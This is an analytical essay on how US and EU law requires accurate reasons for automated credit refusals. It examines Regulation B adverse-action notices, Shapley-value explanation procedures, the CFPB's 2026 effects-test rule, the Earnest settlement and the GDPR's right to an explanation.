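The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. Amendments in 1976 extended the act to race, religion, national origin, age and some other characteristics, and introduced the notices. Shanklin and colleagues find two purposes for the notices in the legislative history. Legislators expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and wanted applicants to learn where they fell short so that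 they could improve their records or correct errors. A false reason defeats both purposes. A lender that refused people for their religion could hide this by citing their debts, and applicants who then paid off their debts would still be refused.

### The wording of Regulation B

Regulation B sets out the details of the act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system also may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. So the stated reasons must be correct and, to a limited extent, complete.

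The law puts correctness above plausibility. The lender has to name the real reason for its decision, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant cannot see what that has to do with repaying a loan.

A stated reason must also be true of the decision it is meant to explain. If a lender scores an application and an employee then reviews it, the notice must give reasons from the stage the applicant failed. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to disclose the main factors behind a credit score they used. Listing those factors, which explain the score but not what the lender did with it, does not satisfy Regulation B.

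The CFPB is much stricter about accuracy than about detail. A notice need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. The regulation doesn't specify how many reasons to give, though the interpretation advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The refused applicant in the loan example could therefore get a notice that read "level of debt; area of residence". Both reasons would be true, but she would not learn that the lender had marked her area as risky, or that changing either factor alone would have got her the loan.

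### Two accepted methods, two different reasons

Under the official interpretation, a lender may choose the reasons in more than one way. It may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed. It may also compare her with the average of all applicants, or use another method that gives substantially similar results.

These methods suit a traditional scorecard, where each factor has its own points. The loan model has a joint effect, so its factors have no separate points to compare, but Shapley values can be used instead. On a scorecard, a Shapley value calculated against the average applicant equals the shortfall the interpretation describes. The highest score the lender approves is 3, and only applicants with low income, high debt and an unflagged postcode score 3.

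| The refused applicant compared with | Low income | High debt | Flagged postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant who only just passed | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| The average of all eight kinds of applicant | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The postcode is the only reason under the first method. Debt ranks first under the second, so a lender that gives only one reason would not mention the postcode. The rule against leaving out a principal reason does not prevent this, because the lender's choice of method largely determines which reasons count as principal.

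### The withdrawn circulars

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to algorithms. The first, as Shanklin and colleagues summarise it, made clear that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. The second, in the copy published by Compliance Alliance, states that a lender breaks the law if its reasons are too broad or vague to tell the applicant the specific principal reason.

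The Bureau withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The Bureau did not question the content or conclusions of any of the documents in its notice, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025).

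The withdrawal did not change the act, Regulation B or the official interpretation. None of the interpretation's comments on notices exempts complex models, so a lender that cannot find out why its neural network refused an applicant still cannot write a compliant notice. Lenders and applicants no longer have an official statement that says this plainly.

### The end of the effects test

A larger change followed in 2026, when the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under this long-standing test, a neutral-looking rule could be unlawful because of its disparate impact. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), was published on 22 April and also added a statement that the act does not provide for the test. It took effect on 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement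 Standards* (2026).

The CFPB bases its argument on the wording of the act, which forbids discrimination on the basis of certain characteristics but, in the Bureau's reading, has no language about the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court found such language in the employment and housing laws under which it has accepted disparate-impact claims. The old test relied on congressional reports rather than the act's wording. The Bureau also worried that lenders who feared liability for unequal results would take race or sex into account to avoid such results.

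Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Many opponents argued that the act's text and history do support the test, and that the test matters more as lenders adopt AI. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for this act, and lawyers at Greenberg Traurig think it is unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau.

The ban on disparate treatment remains. A scoring system may not use any protected characteristic as a variable except age, which a sound system may use if age does not count against elderly applicants. A neutral criterion is unlawful only if somebody designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. The rule did not amend the section on notices, and the Bureau's overview page, CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists notices among the topics Regulation B covers.

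The new rule would make a case against the lender harder to prove. The lender refuses 20% of minority applicants and 10% of majority applicants, and under the old test that gap could have been the start of a claim. An investigator would now have to show that the lender flagged those postcodes in order to disadvantage the minority. Even a correct explanation of the loan model can't prove this, because the model contains the flags but not the reason somebody chose them. The investigator would need emails, meeting notes or witnesses, and a notice that names the postcode can still give an applicant or a lawyer reason to look for them.

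### A procedure from Wells Fargo

Banks that use machine learning need a way to get from a model's output to a short list of reasons. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo published one, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, start from a model that predicts the probability p that an applicant will default. The bank declines anyone whose p is above a threshold. The procedure then works like this:

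1. Convert each probability to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which such models are usually simpler.
2. Choose a reference applicant whom the bank would approve.
3. Divide the difference between the two applicants' log-odds among the features, using Shapley values.
4. Treat strongly correlated features as one factor.
5. Give the factors with the largest shares as the reasons.

Calculating these Shapley values only requires running the model on mixtures of the two applicants. It takes 2ᴷ runs for K features, and Nair and colleagues consider this practical for up to about twenty features, or roughly a million runs. They reject LIME for this purpose because the declined and approved applicants may be far apart, and a formula fitted around one may not hold for the other.

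They demonstrate the procedure on simulated data with ten features for each of 50,000 credit-card customers. The threshold is a 25% chance of default. The reference applicant has the 75th-percentile value of every feature and a 1.6% chance of default. For two refusals, the table shows how much of the difference each factor accounts for.

| Factor | Applicant with a 29.4% chance of default | Applicant with an 85.8% chance of default |
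|---|---|---|
| Age of oldest credit account | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| Recent credit inquiries | 36.2% | 0% |
| Balances | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Share of credit in use | 0.5% | −0.3% |
| Overdue accounts | 0% | 75.7% |

The reasons for the first refusal would be a short credit history and recent inquiries. The reasons for the second would be overdue accounts and a short credit history.

Grouping the features changed the second notice. Before grouping, the features with the largest shares were the number of accounts at least 30 days overdue (31.3%) and the total amount overdue (28.9%), followed by credit history (26.5%), so a notice with two reasons would have listed much the same reason twice.

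But grouping can also make a reason less specific. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large share for a group of revolving-credit features does not show whether the problem was high use, a high balance or a low limit. A lender that groups features because they correlate might also combine a proxy with an ordinary lending criterion. In the population of 1,000 applicants, debt and postcode correlate because people with high debt live mostly in flagged postcodes. A lender that merged the two as "credit risk" would be following the procedure, but its notices would not mention the postcode.

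### The distance to approval

Nair and colleagues do not recommend a particular reference applicant and write that "any reference point will work for our methodology". The shares do add up whichever reference is used, but *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* rightly objects that this does not show the reference was appropriate.

In the demonstration, the reference applicant is far from the approval threshold. The rejected applicant, with a 29.4% chance of default, has log-odds of −0.88, while the threshold is −1.10 and the reference applicant is at −4.12. She missed approval by 0.22, but the procedure explains the whole 3.24 difference between her and the reference applicant. About 93% of that difference is the gap between someone who barely passes and a very safe customer. A small improvement in either of her two main factors would probably have been enough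 for approval, yet the first reason on the notice is the age of her oldest account, which she can only wait to increase.

Nair and colleagues discuss an alternative reference, the closest point at which the applicant would be approved. They caution that the bank estimates the boundary between approval and denial from data, so its position is uncertain, and that each applicant would have a different reference, which may be hard to explain to customers. They also mention restricting the search to features that applicants can change more easily.

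Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the notice favours a reference close to the boundary, because the applicant wants to know why the lender refused her instead of approving her. The official method that uses applicants who only just passed as the reference supports this view. Such a reference is better than a very safe customer, but in the loan model it can leave a reason out of the notice. The refused applicant would get the loan with either low debt or an unflagged postcode. A reference that differs from her in only one of these gives the other a share of zero, even though the refusal depended on both.

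Nair and colleagues also want to restrict the models themselves. They argue that if experts expect risk to rise with a factor, such as the number of overdue accounts, the model should never predict lower risk as that factor rises, because its decisions could not then be explained reasonably. They object to models made of decision trees because their output jumps, so two almost identical applicants can get very different predictions. These restrictions may well produce better credit models and make reasons easier to defend, but they do not make the reasons truer. Regulation B requires a lender to disclose the real reason even if it is strange. A smooth model also still has a threshold at which a tiny difference turns an approval into a refusal.

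### What counts as a principal reason

The procedure treats the factors with the largest Shapley values as the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues argue against this with a credit model in which two factors have a joint effect of 4. The method splits that effect into 2 and 2, and a notice with room for two reasons would omit the joint effect.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in score if corrected alone | In the notice? |
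|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 | yes |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | yes |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | no |
| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 | no |

Suppose the applicant is 3.5 points above the limit. To get the loan, she would need to both correct her missed payments and reduce her inquiries, since neither would be enough alone. Reducing her use of existing credit would be enough by itself, but the notice doesn't list it. If the credit bureau had recorded that use wrongly, she would have no reason to check the entry and might never find the error that led to the denial.

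Splitting the joint effect avoids counting the same four points twice. Shanklin and colleagues accept this as a reason to use Shapley values only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the difference in scores. Regulation B does not define the term that way. It also doesn't require a lender to state how much each factor contributed, so nobody reading the notice would see the double counting.

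In this example, a longer notice would help more than a better ranking. The official interpretation allows four reasons, which would cover everything that raised this applicant's score. But a model with thirty features will often have more than four candidate reasons, and the lender then has to decide what "principal" means. Unless the regulator defines the term, two lenders with the same model can send the same applicant different notices and both claim to have complied.

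### The Earnest settlement

Regulators can still act against inaccurate notices. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company that used AI models to decide on applications. She alleged that its notices had failed to give some refused applicants accurate reasons. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on what would have counted as an accurate reason from such a model.

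The other allegations were mainly about discrimination. One of Earnest's models had used the average default rate of the college an applicant attended, which the attorney general said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Like the flagged postcode, an applicant's college is information about a group she belongs to and not about her own record. A correct notice might have named the college as a reason, but only comparing outcomes across groups could show whom its use harmed. The attorney general relied on state as well as federal law, and the CFPB's new rule does not change state law.

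### European rights to an explanation

European law gives people a right to information about automated decisions, but it has no official commentary on how to choose the reasons. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this includes an explanation of the individual decision.

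In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit standing too low. The information the credit agency later gave her suggested her credit standing was good, so it could hardly have been a correct explanation of the refusal.

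The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. This gives someone other than the company a chance to check whether the explanation is correct by comparing it with the method.

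Before the judgment, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) doubted in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* that counterfactuals alone would satisfy the GDPR, because saying that one feature would have to change reveals little about how the decision was made. They relied on an earlier opinion by one of the court's advocates general, who thought people should generally learn which factors counted and how heavily. The judgment weakens their conclusion, since the court's remark about different data suggests that a good counterfactual may go a long way towards satisfying the GDPR. But telling the refused loan applicant "with low debt, you would have got the loan" would still leave out the postcode.

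Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. People affected by certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, are entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this type from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so people may disagree about whether the postponement applies to it too. Until that is clear, the GDPR is the safer basis for a complaint.

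Fresz and colleagues also describe a duty that directors owe their companies. In 2011 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that directors who rely on outside experts must choose an independent and qualified one, supply all the relevant facts, and check the advice for plausibility. Legal scholars broadly agree that the ruling applies to AI. Some think a director only has to compare the output with market knowledge and experience. Fresz and colleagues reply that the director must examine the advice itself, for example by looking for wrong assumptions or missing information. If they are right, a director needs a correct explanation, because a false one could pass the check while the model's real reasoning went unexamined.

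### Whether the methods are good enough

Fresz and colleagues find correctness the hardest to achieve of the properties these laws call for, because most current methods do not guarantee it. They suggest comparing the results of several methods, but accept that agreement does not prove an explanation is correct. They also think explanations should come with an estimate of how likely they are to be correct. Such an estimate would be useful, but a lender would first need a reliable way to measure correctness.

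*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties taken from earlier research, which it then matches to the duties in the AI Act. Three of the ratings concern faithfulness.

| Method | Names only features that matter | Leaves out only features that don't | Covers the model's full reasoning |
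|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| DiCE, a counterfactual method | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Decision-tree surrogate | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The order is plausible, but SHAP's second 5 is too generous. When the reference applicant also lives in a flagged postcode, exact Shapley values give the postcode zero, although the refusal depended on it. Sovrano and colleagues produced the ratings by asking ChatGPT for first estimates and then revising all of them in the light of published research, without measuring them in experiments. They warn that the resulting compliance scores do not prove legal compliance and are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods. A lender could reasonably use the scores to draw up a shortlist, but could not rely on SHAP's rating to answer a complaint.

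### Technical standards and money-laundering models

In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology included "explanation accuracy" among its four principles of explainable AI. An explanation meets the principle if it correctly reflects the reason for an output, accurately reflects the system's process, or both. The wording does not specify whether an explanation has to match a model's behaviour or its internal reasoning. The institute separates an explanation's accuracy from the decision's accuracy, and accepts that different readers need different amounts of detail. The principles are voluntary and do not prescribe a test, so a company can adopt them without showing that its explanations are true.

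Rules on models that detect money laundering focus on how the bank controls its systems. In 2021, US banking regulators told banks that they could apply general guidance on model risk to these systems but did not have to. That guidance recommends documenting models and having people who did not build them validate them, but it sets no standard for the reasons given for a particular alert.

From July 2027, an EU regulation will allow banks to use AI when they decide whether to accept or keep a customer, as long as a person meaningfully reviews the decision. The customer will be able to get an explanation and challenge the outcome. This right does not cover reports of suspected money laundering, because an explanation could warn a criminal. If a model flags a payment for a false reason, the customer may therefore never find out, and only the bank's staff or the authorities could discover the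 mistake.
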